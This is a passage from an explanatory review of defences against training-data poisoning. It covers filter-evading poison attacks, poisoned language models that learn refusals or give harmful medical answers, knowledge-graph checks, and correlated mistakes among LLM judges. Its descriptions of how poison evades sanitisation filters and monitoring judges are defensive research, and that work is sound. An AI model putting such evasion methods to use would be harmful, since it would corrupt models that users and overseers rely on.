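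One detector, Anagram, caught none of the attack packets when Cretu and colleagues trained it on the raw traffic, and all of them when they trained it on the traffic left after the vote. The detection rate of a second detector, Payl, rose from 0 to 77 per cent on one server, from 40 to 61 per cent on another and from 64 to 87 per cent on the third. Anagram's false alarm rate rose slightly, to between 0.10 and 0.34 per cent. On one server with 656,000 test packets, a rate of 0.34 per cent is about 2,200 false alarms, compared with only 70 real attack packets.

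Cretu and colleagues proposed sending flagged packets to a copy of the server with extra monitoring, to see whether they carried out an attack. This is a full outside reference, because the result depends on what the packet does, not on what other traffic looks like. Checking all traffic this way would be too slow, since one of the monitoring tools they considered adds 4,400 per cent overhead. Training text has no direct equivalent, because nobody can run a document to find out whether it is poisoned.

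The vote fails against an attacker who keeps attacking the same site, because the slices are all recordings of that site and the attacker can reach every one. When the researchers placed one attack packet in every slice and in the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to 29, 38 and 36 per cent on the three servers. Similarly, the toaster hoax was in Wikipedia's snapshots for about a decade.

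To counter the poisoning, the servers shared their models of abnormal traffic. Each server then removed from its own training data anything that another server's model classed as abnormal. This restored detection to 100 per cent when one of the three servers was poisoned. A quick version took under half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms. A slower version took 11 to 33 minutes and didn't increase them.

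Sharing works only if another site has seen the same attack and recognised it as abnormal. A site that received the attack constantly would have learned to treat it as normal. A dishonest participant could also label legitimate traffic as abnormal, a problem that Cretu and colleagues left aside.

### Attackers who know the filter

The attacks in these experiments were not designed to get past the defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested poison designed to pass five common filters, each of which removes the most unusual 5 per cent of points in each class. The first filter measures how far a point lies from the centre of its class, and the second measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The third removes points that a trained model fits badly, the fourth removes points that depart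 from the main patterns in the data, and the fifth removes points that lie far from their nearest neighbours.

These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. But their own attacks, which added 3 per cent poisoned data, raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent, whichever of the five filters was in use.

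The attacks combine two methods. To pass the filters that detect isolated points, the attacker puts the poison in tight clusters, so that each poisoned point has close neighbours. For simple two-class models, two distinct points, repeated many times, can provably do as much damage as a more varied attack. To pass the distance filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful points within the permitted distance.

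The results depend heavily on the data. One of the attacks raised the error from 1 to 8 per cent on photographs of dogs and fish but had almost no effect on images of the digits 1 and 7, for which earlier work had proved that the two distance filters limit the damage. The attacker was also unusually well informed, with access to the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers and the attacks aimed to increase average error, so the experiments provide little evidence about backdoors in language models.

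All five filters learn what is normal from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so they have no outside reference. Checking against a trusted sample would probably defeat the clustering trick, because the poisoned points would have no poisoned neighbours there. It would help the distance filters much less. Koh and colleagues found that 3 per cent poison hardly moves the class centres, so a filter built from clean data would draw nearly the same boundaries, and the attacker could still place poison just inside them.

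According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have since tried removing suspicious samples before training, limiting the influence of unreliable samples during training, and using a small clean set afterwards to detect or repair a poisoned model. Most defences applied after training depend on an outside reference.

Filtering by loss has also done poorly on language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studied poison that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The researchers discarded the half of a fine-tuning set with the highest loss, which removed only 48 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. If 100 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, that would leave 52 among 5,000, raising the poisoned share from 1 to 1.04 per cent. The researchers found that refusing is easier for a model to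 learn than writing an answer, which would explain why the poisoned examples didn't have unusually high loss.

### Planted medical misinformation

Medicine is a promising field for an outside reference because experts have already compiled large collections of checked facts. A team led by Daniel Alber tested one in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset.

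That dataset was The Pile. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics accounted for about 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

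The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001 per cent, and more than 7 per cent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Models make medical mistakes without any poisoning, so the increase over a clean model matters more than the 7 per cent. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes that increase only as a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

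The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate. Those articles would total 20 million tokens, nearly 50 times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The $100 doesn't cover getting the articles into a corpus. If they made it through collection and filtering as rarely as the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, the attacker would need about 30 million attempts.

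The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. The benchmarks came from a different source than the training data, and nobody had tampered with them, but they didn't reveal the poisoning, probably because few of their questions covered what the attacker had changed. An independent reference therefore also needs to cover the attacker's subject. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the clinical use of these models, cites the study as evidence that benchmark scores can't be the main sign of safety. Prompt engineering and further training on instructions failed to repair the models.

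A check against a biomedical knowledge graph worked much better. A knowledge graph is a database of concepts and the relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The team's program picks out medical terms in a model's answer and checks the phrases that connect them against the graph. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. If 7 per cent of answers were harmful and the check caught them at that rate, about 0.6 per cent of all answers would be harmful and unflagged.

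Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, which determine whether people can use such a check. If the check also flagged a tenth of the correct answers, then out of 1,000 answers, 70 of them harmful, it would flag about 64 harmful ones and 93 correct ones, and a doctor might start to ignore the warnings. The program also has to handle statements that the graph neither supports nor contradicts. Flagging them would penalise new discoveries, but letting them through would admit any falsehood about a subject the graph doesn't cover.

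The check screens the model's output rather than its training data, so the poison stays in the model, and anyone who uses the model without the check is unprotected. Like voting among models, the check works without anyone knowing the trigger, because it examines the triggered answer. But it would not catch a backdoor that produces gibberish or malicious code, because these contain no medical claims.

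The graph is only partly independent of the training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that such graphs are built from the medical literature, and they investigated whether text written by a language model could corrupt one. Published papers are harder to plant than web pages, so the graph is still a better reference than another crawl. But one fraudulent paper could enter both the graph and the training corpus, and the check would then confirm its false claim. Even without fraud, the literature includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

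### Language models as judges of data

Few fields have a ready-made database of facts, so developers often use a language model to judge whether a document or an answer is good. The reference is then whatever the judge learned in training, usually from web text and quite possibly from the same crawls as the data under review.

Using a judge from a different company may not help much, since the judges in Hossain and colleagues' panels shared many mistakes even across companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face.

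| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed, so the best available judge may share more mistakes with other good models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a developer who relied on documentation would have counted them as independent.

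Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge would also get 50 of those 100 wrong. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would approve about 17 of the model's wrong answers. At the average agreement rate on Helm, it would approve 30. Kim and colleagues found that judges did overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models.

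Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure of similarity that corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on ten-option questions would agree about 81 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.47. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of counting only their first choices.

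Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Models more similar to the judge scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real quality, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged the 7-billion-parameter version to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

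Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even across developers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right on about 98 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

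All these measurements concern ordinary mistakes, and deliberate poison can be harder for a judge to catch. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive data filtering even when the judge is a language model given a full description of the attack.

### How an agreement formed

The record of how a group of answers came to agree may show whether to trust them. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Wrong* with a system that answers medical exam questions. The system draws eight answers from one language model. If they differ, it retrieves medical documents relevant to the disagreement and draws eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

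The researchers scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On a benchmark called MedQA, the share of answers that agreed at the end scored 0.512. The score is low partly because the system keeps going until the answers agree and tells the model to converge. A signal that combined 34 features of the record, such as how agreement changed between rounds and how long a minority answer lasted, scored 0.696.

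Most of that improvement doesn't require the full record. Agreement in the first round alone scored 0.677, which suggests that the main mistake is measuring agreement after the system has forced it. The error rate was 13.4 per cent when all eight answers agreed immediately and 58.2 per cent when agreement took until the fourth round. The equivalent for corpora would be to measure agreement before filtering, deduplication and copying between sources have made them more alike.

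Answers are hardest to check when they agree immediately. This happened on 746 of the MedQA questions (59 per cent), and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder benchmark, 79 per cent of the immediate agreements were wrong. All eight answers came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiment measures one model's consistency, not agreement between separate sources.

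To test these cases, Wang and colleagues had the system search its medical library for evidence against the unanimous answer, then asked the model again with those documents supplied. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of those where it had been right. The content of the documents mattered, since instructing the model to argue the opposite case without any documents changed none of the 746 answers.

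This signal is real but weak. In a version of the MedQA test with a neutral instruction, the majority answer changed in 12.0 per cent of the wrong cases and 3.6 per cent of the right ones. That is about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, so most of the changed answers had been correct. Wang and colleagues combined the test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported each other, and let the system abstain when the combined score was low. It then answered 55 per cent of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0 per cent instead of 13.4. The method also depends on the library, which may have its own data voids.
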